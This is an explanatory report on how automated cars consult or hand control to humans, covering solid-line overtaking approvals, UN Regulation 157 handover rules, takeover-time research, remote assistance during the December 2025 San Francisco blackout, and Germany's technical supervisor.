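Only one expert, who had a legal background, explicitly said that the car *should* stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should overtake despite the line. They argued that following might hold up traffic, increase emissions and annoy the passenger, and that a car close behind might make the cyclist nervous. These experts thought the law still mattered, but that the car could break it when strict compliance led to a worse result for everyone on the road.

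Safety was the one reason the experts did not compromise on, but they disagreed about what it required. One thought staying behind was safer because overtaking is risky, while another thought a slow car disrupting traffic was the greater danger. The researchers had asked for predictions, so the opinions about what the car should do come only from those who volunteered them, not from a vote.

The case for passing a parked truck is stronger than the case for passing a cyclist, because a cyclist keeps moving and may soon turn off, while a truck can block the lane for an hour. But the experts insisted most on the opposite lane being empty, and they could see that it was. A car behind the truck doesn't have that information.

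The car should check the local law before it asks anyone. One expert said that in the United Kingdom a driver may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph in this situation. If the law has an exception for the obstacle, the car can ask about the view as it would at a broken line. If there is no exception, the car should wait or look for another route, because the driver's approval doesn't make passing lawful. A Level 2 driver can still take the wheel and drive past, as some of the experts predicted, but that is the driver's own decision.

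Manufacturers and regulators could instead agree in advance on narrow conditions under which a car may cross a solid line. This would be better than leaving the decision to individual drivers, who want to arrive on time and may not think of the people in the oncoming lane.

In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) places these reasons within a broader theory. People first debated "meaningful human control" because of automated weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later turned it into a theory with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, and the tracing condition requires that responsibility for the outcome can be traced to a person.

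Tracking requires more than obeying the person in the car. At the solid line, the relevant people include the cyclist, oncoming drivers and the lawmakers who wanted to prevent overtaking there. Consulting the driver brings in only the driver's reasons, so the car has to represent everyone else's in some other way.

Suryana's dissertation proposes doing this with a supervisory layer added alongside the existing planning software. The planner produces possible paths, and the layer evaluates them against the reasons of the people affected. One chapter applies this to overtaking, scoring each path for several people and measuring the balance between them. Engineers could add such a layer without designing a new controller. They would still have to decide how much the driver's meeting counts against the cyclist's comfort, which is a moral decision even when it is expressed as a number in the software.

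The car can record who approved the pass and when, but this doesn't show that the tracing condition is met, because the driver may have tapped "yes" without understanding what they were approving. Suryana concludes from simulator experiments that behavioural data capture only some aspects of tracking, and that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

### Approval by habit

A driver who has approved thirty passes without incident may approve the next one without looking. Even a driver who looks may see little more than the car does, because the truck blocks both views. In either case, asking the driver would not make the pass safer, and the record would make them seem responsible for a decision they hardly made.

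A high approval rate doesn't show whether this is happening. The parking suggestions mentioned earlier, which drivers accepted 95% of the time, may have been very good, or the drivers may not have thought about them much. Suppose the road past the truck is clear in 95% of cases, and an attentive driver refuses whenever it is not. This driver has a 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, chance of approving twenty passes in a row. A driver who never looks would approve all twenty, so twenty approvals aren't enough to tell the two drivers apart.

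A driver who always taps "yes" is a serious problem for a planner that learns from approvals. Basich and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their system reaches the optimal level of autonomy given the person's true pattern of responses. One assumption is that the person answers consistently, and this driver does. The planner would correctly learn that the driver approves everything, and might then ask for permission to pass with less human involvement, which the driver would probably also approve.

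The car can check many of the driver's answers itself, because its sensors get a view of the oncoming lane as it edges out from behind the truck. An approval should therefore allow only the edging out, at walking pace, and the car should continue only if its sensors also find the lane clear. If they detect an oncoming vehicle a moment after the driver called the road clear, the car stops while it can still pull back and records a wrong approval. After several wrong approvals, it should stop relying on that driver's answers. The number of wrong approvals is a much better measure of attention than the rate of approval. Edging out does carry some risk, particularly if a motorcycle is passing close to the truck.

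The car also needs to store the answers separately for each person, since a careful driver and a careless one may share it. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extended the planner to represent several operators and changes in their behaviour over time. A car using such a model could treat a driver's approvals differently late at night, if that driver tends to make more mistakes then.

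The wording of the question can also help. "Shall I pass?" invites a quick "yes", whereas "Can you see past the truck?" prompts the driver to look. The screen could offer the answers "It's clear", "Something is coming" and "I can't see". Without the last answer, a driver with a poor view has to guess or refuse. The car could also use an eye tracker, like the one in *Hybrid Eyes*, and accept an approval only if the driver has just looked at the road beyond the truck. This would exclude drivers who didn't look at all, but not those who looked without paying attention.

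Asking less often should also keep drivers more attentive. Herrmann argues that intervention should be an exception, and that makers should reconfigure or replace an automated system that people routinely have to correct. If a delivery truck blocks the same street every morning, the car could take another street instead of asking for approval each day. Suryana goes further in a proposition accompanying the dissertation, claiming that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a car that drives smoothly and only occasionally asks a question will have trouble keeping its driver alert, however well it words the question.

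If the driver can't see past the truck either, the car should not ask for approval, since the driver would be guessing. The car can wait for the truck to leave or take another street. A robotaxi has even less reason to ask its passengers, who usually sit in the back, so its operator may send the question to a remote assistant.

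## Handing control back to a driver: the ten-second rule of UN Regulation 157

When an automated motorway system reaches the end of the section it can handle, the driver has to take over the driving, not just answer a question as in the parked-truck example. UN Regulation 157 sets out how the car must hand over control. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

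The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023, printed in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself when it makes a safety stop. Regulators have since adopted four supplements. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a web page with entries up to 2025, summarizes them as covering data recording, electromagnetic interference, the system's status after the engine starts, and lane changes. None of the summaries mentions the ten-second rule. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists a fifth supplement for the UN vote in June 2026.

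### What starts a handover

The car issues a transition demand for several kinds of reasons, and the regulation sets the timing for each.

| Trigger | Example | When the demand must come |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The exit where the route leaves the motorway | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
| Unplanned event | Road works, bad weather, missing lane markings | When the car detects it |
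| Fault in the system | A failed sensor | Immediately on detection |
| Driver not in place | An empty seat for more than a second, or an unbuckled belt | Once the car detects it |
| Driver apparently unavailable | Closed eyes | After at most 15 seconds of continuous warning |
| Driver uses a control | A firm press on the brake or accelerator, or use of the indicator | Immediately for the pedals; the regulation gives no separate time for the indicator |

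For a planned event, the latest moment for the demand depends on the car's speed. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the limit it should normally aim to stay within, it needs another 163 metres to stop, so it must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h the two distances are 167 and 35 metres, so about 200 metres is enough.

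An unplanned event may leave much less time. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in just over four seconds. If its sensors detect a load fallen from a truck at 150 metres, the car will reach it long before the ten seconds are over, so the driver cannot be relied on to prevent the crash. The regulation requires the system to keep driving during the transition demand and to be able to stop by itself for a blocked lane. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 130 metres, which leaves the system about half a second to react.

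In some Level 2 cars, a driver taps the indicator to request a lane change, and the car does the steering. Under Regulation 157, the same tap starts a handover. A manufacturer that wants to let the driver suggest a lane change while the system keeps driving would need a different control.

### Checking that the driver is available

A transition demand is useless if the driver is asleep, so the car has to monitor the driver throughout the trip. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples include blinking, deliberate head or body movements, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. If the signs are missing, the car immediately warns the driver, and it issues the transition demand after at most 15 seconds of warning.

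These intervals can add up to 55 seconds. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has registered both signs, and the manufacturer uses the longest intervals allowed. The car may take 30 seconds to determine that the driver is unavailable, warn for 15 seconds, and then wait ten seconds after the demand before beginning its safety stop. At a constant 130 km/h, it travels almost two kilometres in that time. The system is still driving, so the delay is much less dangerous than in a Level 2 car, but nobody would be ready to help if a fault occurred.

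The driver may watch a film on the car's built-in screen, since the system only has to confirm that the driver can respond. The car must switch off such entertainment as soon as it issues a transition demand. This requirement applies only to on-board displays, so a driver who is holding a phone has to put it down on their own initiative and may delay doing so.

### From the demand to the safety stop

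The demand starts with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. The display must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Within four seconds the car has to escalate the demand and, unless it is standing still, add a vibration if it hasn't already used one. The car may slow down during the demand but shouldn't stop unless the situation requires it.

| Time since the demand | What the car does | Distance covered at 60 km/h | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
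|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Issues the demand and switches off the film | 0 metres | 0 metres |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the demand, with a vibration | 67 metres | 144 metres |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins the safety stop | 167 metres | 361 metres |
| About 14 seconds at 60 km/h, 19 seconds at 130 km/h | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 201 metres | 524 metres |

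The distances assume the car keeps its speed until the safety stop. If it instead slows steadily from 130 to 80 km/h during the ten seconds, it covers 292 metres and needs only another 62 metres to stop. The driver also takes over a slower car, but slowing down on a fast motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind.

The United Nations text sets ten seconds as a minimum but sets no general maximum, so a manufacturer can give the driver 15 or 20 seconds if the road ahead permits. To allow more time before a planned event, the car must ask the driver to take over earlier, by 36 metres for each extra second at 130 km/h.

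If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car carries out what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, the default action of a handover, which brings the car to its minimal risk condition. The car switches on the hazard lights and looks for the least risky place to stop. This may be the hard shoulder, if the car can change lanes and the traffic allows it. Otherwise the car stops in its own lane. The driver can take over at any time during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

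After a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure or a fault in an essential control unit, the car may begin the safety stop at once instead of waiting ten seconds. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures it treats this way. If a collision is imminent, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for anyone, by braking hard or steering around the obstacle. Emergency braking doesn't by itself lead to a handover, and the system continues to drive once the danger has passed.

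### What ends the demand

Accidentally touching the wheel should not put a driver in charge of the car. During a transition demand, the system can switch off when it detects that the driver is holding the wheel and is attentive. To count as attentive, the driver must be looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the driving task. The driver can also take over by steering, or by holding the wheel and using a pedal. The force needed to override the steering must depend partly on whether the driver seems attentive.

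Once the driver has taken over, the car may not drop to a lower level of automation and keep steering. It may help with gradually decreasing steering corrections, and emergency braking stays available. Without this rule, a driver who felt the car holding its lane after the handover might reasonably believe that it was still responsible for the driving.

The car also records the reason for each transition demand, how the driver switched the system off and the start of any safety stop, each with the time to the second. An investigator can therefore tell whether a driver responded after three seconds or nine, but would find it harder to tell whether the response came just before or just after the tenth second.

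### What the tests check

Before a manufacturer can sell the system, an approval authority has to test it on a closed track and on public roads. Pass and fail criteria come only from the technical requirements, and the authority picks the speeds, targets and road shapes. It verifies that planned and unplanned events trigger a demand that the driver take over, that the demand escalates, and that the safety stop follows if nobody responds. It also checks what happens when the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat. Testers may induce faults or bring the car to the edge of its operational design domain.

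In an invented example of a test at 130 km/h, the tester ignores the demand. The car issues it 600 metres before an exit, adds the vibration after 3.5 seconds and starts braking at 4 m/s² after 10.5 seconds. It stops 58 metres before the exit and passes on these points. If it had issued the demand at 500 metres and otherwise behaved the same way, it would have stopped 42 metres past the exit and failed. Braking after eight seconds instead would have stopped it in time, but it would still have failed.

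The public-road tests put less weight on the handover. They must include the driver overriding the system with the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, but the end of a motorway, tunnels, toll stations and work zones are only recommended scenarios. The car must be free of faults on public roads, so the authority tests failures elsewhere. It must check the response to a fault in at least one component, but need not test several simultaneous faults.

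The authority examines the car. The regulation requires the demand to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, which depends on the driver as well, but none of the prescribed track tests measures how many ordinary drivers take over safely after watching a film for half an hour. A car can meet every time limit and still hand control to a driver who doesn't know what is in the next lane.

### How long drivers need

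Most measurements of takeover time come from simulators. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The mean takeover time across the experimental conditions was about 2.7 seconds, well under ten seconds, but the means of individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when the situation was less urgent, when they were holding a device and when they were doing something that required them to look away from the road. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, but drivers on a real motorway usually haven't had that practice.

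The average is hard to apply because urgency affects how quickly drivers respond. Many experiments put an obstacle in front of the car, which makes people react quickly, but a driver approaching a planned exit has no such reason to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton studied non-urgent handovers in 2017, with 26 drivers in a simulator. Drivers who had been watching the road took a median of 4.6 seconds to resume control, and those who had been reading took 6.1 seconds. The slowest response in each condition took more than 20 seconds. Regulation 157 would have let the car start its safety stop well before the slowest drivers took the wheel, although a vibration after four seconds might have hurried them.

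Two groups of drivers can have the same median takeover time but differ greatly in how many respond too late. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of six seconds. If the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 4% of drivers take longer than ten seconds. If it is 0.5, about 15% do. These values are invented, but Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean takeover time also had a wider spread, so a slow average is a sign that some drivers are very slow. A manufacturer should therefore choose the waiting time from the slow end of the distribution, as Eriksson and Stanton recommended.

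Drivers use part of the ten seconds to notice the demand. The video watchers in the notification-timing study needed about six seconds to notice, but drivers should notice a transition demand much sooner, because it must be loud and clear and the film stops when it begins. A driver who did need six seconds would have only four left to look up, grasp the wheel and work out what to do.

### Hands on the wheel and a picture of the road

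Most of these studies time drivers until their first steering or pedal input. This measures how quickly drivers can get back to the controls, but not whether they know where the other vehicles are.

Lu, Coster and de Winter tested the second ability separately in 2017. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between one and 20 seconds, then had them place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to somewhere between seven and 12 seconds. Their judgements of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants only had to watch, whereas a driver taking over also has to put down a book and find the pedals.

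Ten seconds may be enough for a driver to see a car in the next lane, but not to judge whether it is catching up. This hardly matters if the driver only has to stay in the lane, but it matters a lot if the exit is 300 metres ahead and a truck is in the way. Steering can also take time to stabilise. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that this took drivers 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover.

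The attentiveness check in Regulation 157 closes only part of this gap. A camera can confirm that the driver is looking at the road, but a driver who looked up half a second ago passes the same check as one who has watched for the whole ten seconds. Manufacturers can easily remedy this for planned events. The car knows about the exit minutes in advance, so it can notify the driver ("Your exit is in three kilometres, and you'll need to drive from there") long before it issues the formal demand. The driver can then finish reading, look around and take over when ready. The early notice has little downside, since nearly every driver will have to take over anyway.

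### Predicting the individual driver

The same fixed time applies to a driver who is watching the road and one who is absorbed in a novel. Safe-SCAD (Safety of Shared Control in Autonomous Driving), a project led by the University of York, took a different approach, in which the car estimates how the driver would respond at that moment and acts on the estimate before it needs to hand over control.

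The method works as a loop. Sensors measure the state of the car and the driver's eye movements, heart rate and similar signals. A neural network uses these measurements to estimate how attentive the driver is or how they would take over. A controller then determines whether and how to alert the driver, and whether to slow the car. In DeepTake, a related system that Pakdamanian and colleagues presented in 2021, the network used simulator data to predict whether drivers would take over (96% accuracy), which class their takeover time would fall into (93%) and how well they would take over (83%).

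Because the network will sometimes be wrong, Calinescu and colleagues at York designed the controller to account for its errors. They first use verification tools to check individual predictions, for instance by proving that no small change in the sensor readings would alter the result. They then measure how often the network is wrong on predictions that pass such a check and on those that don't. These error rates go into a Markov model, the kind Vermunt used to plan handovers. Software searches for controllers that provably keep the risk in the model below a set limit, and among these for the best compromises between risk and the nuisance of frequent alerts.

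The proof covers only the model, so its guarantee may not hold for a tired 70-year-old on a wet motorway if the error rates were measured on young volunteers in a simulator. A prediction can also be wrong about the person even when small changes in the sensor readings don't affect it. The approach is still more informative than a fixed time, because its assumptions are written down and researchers can test them.

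As an invented example, suppose that in 50 out of 1,000 demands the driver would need more than ten seconds. The network flags 45 of these drivers, but also 48 of the 950 who would have been fast enough, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. If the car responds to a flag by issuing the demand 20 seconds earlier, it slightly annoys the 48 and probably prevents most of the 45 safety stops. The same predictions would be a poor reason to refuse to hand over control or to give any driver less time.

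Regulation 157 permits the first use, because its ten seconds are a minimum, but not the second. Unless there is a severe failure, the car must wait ten seconds after the demand before it begins the safety stop, even if the network is almost certain that the driver is unconscious. The wait is sensible because the prediction may be wrong, but it delays help for a driver who really has collapsed.

### Who is responsible during the ten seconds

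The time limit also has legal consequences. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to drive an authorised car while its automated feature is driving. The user-in-charge is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives, including when it speeds, but still has other duties, such as insuring the car and being fit to take over. The company behind the system is responsible to the regulator for how the system drives.

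A transition demand starts a transition period, during which this protection continues. The protection ends when the person takes control or the period runs out, whichever comes first. The authorisation requirements for each feature must allow enough time for the person to prepare and take over, but the Act does not set this time at ten seconds. The car must also be able to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond.

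If the period is ten seconds and the car drifts out of its lane after six, while the person is still putting down a book, the person is protected. If they ignore the demand and the car stops in a traffic lane after 15 seconds, they may have to answer for it as a driver, even though they never touched the wheel. A conscientious person who grabs the wheel after two seconds becomes the driver at once, with only a rough idea of the traffic around them. They would have been better protected if they had looked around for another six seconds first. A manufacturer could reduce this problem by teaching owners that they don't have to take the wheel as soon as they hear the signal.

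The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but most of it needed further regulations before it could take effect. In June 2025, the government brought forward pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026 and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. A car needs British authorisation before anyone in it can count as a user-in-charge, even if it has international approval under Regulation 157.

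### The new UN rules on automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. In June 2026, the UN forum adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving systems. It applies to cars, buses and goods vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives its number as 185. ERTICO reported that the forum also amended around ninety existing regulations, partly to accommodate vehicles without traditional driver controls.

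The approval method also differs. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new rules rely less on strict pass-fail tests than on three requirements for the manufacturer. It must have a safety management system, meaning organised procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must present a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe. It must also monitor its vehicles on the road and report problems.

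A parallel set of rules serves countries with other approval systems, including the United States. Its requirements include validation in simulation, on a track and in real traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China's representative told the working party that her country's regulation builds on this draft with additional and more detailed provisions, so requirements may still differ between markets.

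For a car that hands over to a driver, this approach could produce better evidence than timing the wait. An assessor could expect the safety case to show how the manufacturer chose the waiting time, which drivers it tested, what they were doing beforehand and what happened to the slowest. Reports from the road would then show whether safety stops are more common than the manufacturer predicted. But assessing a safety case takes judgement. Anybody can check whether a car waited ten seconds, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether a study of 26 people in a simulator is enough.

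## Asking a remote assistant instead: the San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to. When its software cannot interpret the road ahead with confidence, the car can send a question to a remote assistant, who may be in another country. This suits cases where a single car has an unusual problem. But on 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco gave hundreds of Waymo cars the same problem in one evening, and some waited at dark traffic lights for an answer.

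### What the car sends and what the assistant can answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car consults a remote assistant. The assistant sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the recording to see how the situation arose. Mostly the car asks a question and the assistant answers it. For example, if the cones at a construction site are in an unusual pattern, the car may ask which lane they close. In harder cases the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path for it to consider. The car stays in control throughout and keeps looking for its own solution.

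In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), about their remote assistants. Waymo replied that no assistant watches a particular car. Each request goes to somebody who is free and certified for that kind of question, and the answer reaches the car within seconds on average. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo says that in most cases the car resolves its question before the person answers. The car can also reject or delay a suggestion. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into that path.

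All of this is consultation, since the car does the driving. Tesla's remote staff, however, can drive the car as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph, which amounts to a handover to somebody outside the car. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but the company told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

The car's ability to reject an answer protects it from only some mistakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can check a proposed path against a cyclist its sensors detect, but when it asks for a fact it can't establish itself, it may have no way to check the answer.

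Markey's office also criticises the delay on the data link. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 km/h, a car moves about two metres in 250 milliseconds. This delay would matter a great deal if assistants steered the cars remotely, but a car stopped at a junction loses far more time if no assistant is free.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars ask for help. Waymo argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests on their own. That is a fair point, but the number also determines how many assistants the company needs when something goes wrong across a whole city.

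### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The timeline below combines the city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), with the one Waymo (2026) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights fail, and for some hours Waymo's cars cross dark junctions without notable problems |
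| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to call cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and answers take longer |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
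| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about automated cars |

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and then takes its turn. The cars could apply this rule alone, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe and appropriate to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days of the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it first began deploying its cars. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent requests faster than the assistants could handle them.

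The cars' default action while waiting for an answer made this much worse. For most questions, a car keeps working towards its own answer, but Waymo told the commission that at the dark lights its cars waited until an assistant had dealt with the request. The first version of the Electric Elves software had the same flaw, but the Waymo cars were waiting at junctions, in front of other traffic.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops, nearly two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and needed outside help under the commission's definition. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops. These figures do not measure the effect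 of the confirmation requests alone, since some cars stopped because of ordinary congestion and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The city counted 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stuck Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases of police or firefighters moving its cars, while the city had records of at least four. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the same surge in requests from its cars had slowed the hotline, which delayed the people trying to get the cars out of the way.

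Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's managers could have suspended the service earlier. But the cars' own instructions were to wait for an answer, however long it took, which would have caused trouble in any power cut large enough to overload the assistants.

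### Why a rule that suits one car can fail for a thousand

In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 cars on the road, and a remote assistant needs one minute for each answer.

| | Ordinary hour | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from each car | One every two hours | Ten an hour |
| Questions from all 1,000 cars | 500 an hour | 10,000 an hour |
| Assistants kept busy | About 8 | About 167 |

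Twelve assistants can answer 720 questions an hour. That is enough if the cars' questions are independent, because the total will then exceed 570 only about once in a thousand hours. During a power cut the questions are not independent, because every car encounters dark traffic lights for the same reason.

Suppose the company still has twelve assistants when the power fails. Each car drives for five minutes after an answer, then reaches another dark junction and waits for a reply. The assistants release twelve cars a minute. Once the queue has built up, about 60 cars are driving at any moment, 12 are getting an answer and 928 are waiting. The average wait is 77 minutes. The day before, the same rule caused almost no waiting with the same cars and staff.

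The earlier consultation threshold, c < r × L, can account for this if the company keeps its values up to date. The chance of a correct answer in time, r, is close to 1 when an assistant is free but close to 0 when the wait is 77 minutes, so the car should then stop asking. The cost of a question, c, also rises because each question now delays other cars. In a queue of 240 cars, a needless one-minute question at the front delays each car behind it by five seconds, or 20 minutes in total. The company's computers have the queue length and could send every car the expected wait.

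A car that stops asking still has to decide what to do. If it is confident that the light is dark, it can treat the junction as a four-way stop. If it suspects that the light is working but hidden by glare, it should not guess that it can cross, but it may be able to turn onto another road or pull over before the junction instead of waiting at the front of the queue.

Cars can also share answers. If the lights are out at 300 junctions and each answer stays valid for ten minutes, the fleet needs 1,800 answers an hour instead of 10,000, which keeps 30 assistants busy. Cars can share the answer that a light is out, but each car has to determine for itself whether the junction is clear, because that changes from second to second.

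The order in which remote assistants answer cars also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If assistants treat each car as independent, they may first help a car at the back of a jam, although it cannot move until the one in front does. They should start with the car whose departure would free an ambulance or the most other cars.

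Another approach is to have fewer cars on the road. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders. This has to happen early, because cars already out can't leave the road immediately. When Waymo suspended its service, they still had to finish their trips, reach a depot or find somewhere to park, and some probably had to cross more dark junctions on the way.

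### What Waymo changed afterwards

Waymo told the commission in January 2026 that its staff now receive an alert when requests about failed traffic lights suddenly increase, and that they can now mark a whole region as having a blackout. The cars receive this mark as additional context and send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, went further at the March hearing, saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

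Waymo has in effect replaced thousands of questions about single junctions with one decision about a region. Unlike hiring more assistants, this addresses the cause of the queue, but it depends on staff marking the region in time. On 20 December the lights began to fail at noon, but requests did not rise sharply until about 5 p.m., so an alert based on requests alone might have come less than an hour before Waymo suspended the service. With data from the power company or the city's traffic lights, staff could have acted hours earlier.

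The change could also keep a car from asking for help when it should. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that applies the four-way-stop rule there may drive against an officer's signal. The car should therefore use the regional mark only to decide whether the light is out. If it detects somebody in the road waving at vehicles and cannot interpret the gestures, it still has a good reason to ask a remote assistant.

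The Voice of San Francisco reported that supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led the hearing, also wanted Waymo to employ more staff and be able to call on many more in an emergency. He contrasted the nearly hour-long hotline call with a new state law under which, he said, companies have 30 seconds to respond to emergency requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. If all of them could answer any question and each answer took a minute, they could give each car about 1.4 answers an hour.

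Even a well-staffed centre cannot move a car that does not move on its own. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### When the connection itself may be lost

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. These cars may have lost contact with the company, whereas the cars in San Francisco could reach theirs but had to wait for a person. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reported that the robotaxis did not pull over, and that some stood in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. There were minor collisions but no reported injuries.

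The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", and Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation. Other accounts suggested that the cars had lost their connection. A police officer told Financial News (2026) that around 100 cars had lost their signals at the same time, and according to EVMagz, Apollo Go's customer service staff mentioned network abnormalities. Baidu had not explained the cause when Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) appeared on 2 April. A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped at once, but so would a fault in a central server or a bad software update.

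Whatever happened in Wuhan, a designer has to assume that the connection will sometimes fail for many cars at once. Each car must therefore store its default action and be able to carry it out without any message from outside. The American companies told Markey that their vehicles can do this. Waymo said its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over, and Aurora said its trucks can leave the motorway if no assistant responds. Regulators could test these claims by cutting the connection to several cars at once on a closed road.

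Stopping in the lane is dangerous on a ring road, and a hundred cars doing it at once can block a city, though it is a simple default and may be acceptable for one car on a quiet street. A car at 60 km/h covers a kilometre in a minute, so many of the Wuhan cars could probably have reached an exit within a few minutes if their driving software was still working. A car that isn't waiting for an answer from a remote assistant when the connection fails has little reason to stop in traffic.

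Passengers also need information that doesn't depend on the link to the remote assistant. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that some cars stood for over 30 minutes while the app showed the trips as normal and customer service was unreachable. An emergency button unlocked the doors, but many passengers thought it too dangerous to step out among moving vehicles. The car could at least have played a recorded message to tell them that it had stopped because of a fault and whether to stay inside.

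Waymo's new regional mark has a related weakness, because it has to reach the cars over the network. San Francisco's officials warned the commission to expect widespread failures of both power and communications, for instance after an earthquake. If the mobile network fails before staff have marked the region, the cars will encounter dark traffic lights with neither the mark nor anyone to ask. They therefore need a rule for that situation that doesn't require waiting for an answer.

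### Germany's technical supervisor

The American companies decide for themselves when their cars ask for remote assistance, and Markey's office found no federal standards for it. Germany partly regulates this through its Road Traffic Act, which was amended in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved operating areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. This person can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the car from outside, but does not drive it.

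The car consults the supervisor when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition, then propose possible manoeuvres and send the data needed to judge them. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the data allow an assessment of the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The car must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would put people at risk, and stay in or return to the minimal risk condition. It must also stay in or return to that condition if the radio link to the supervisor breaks.

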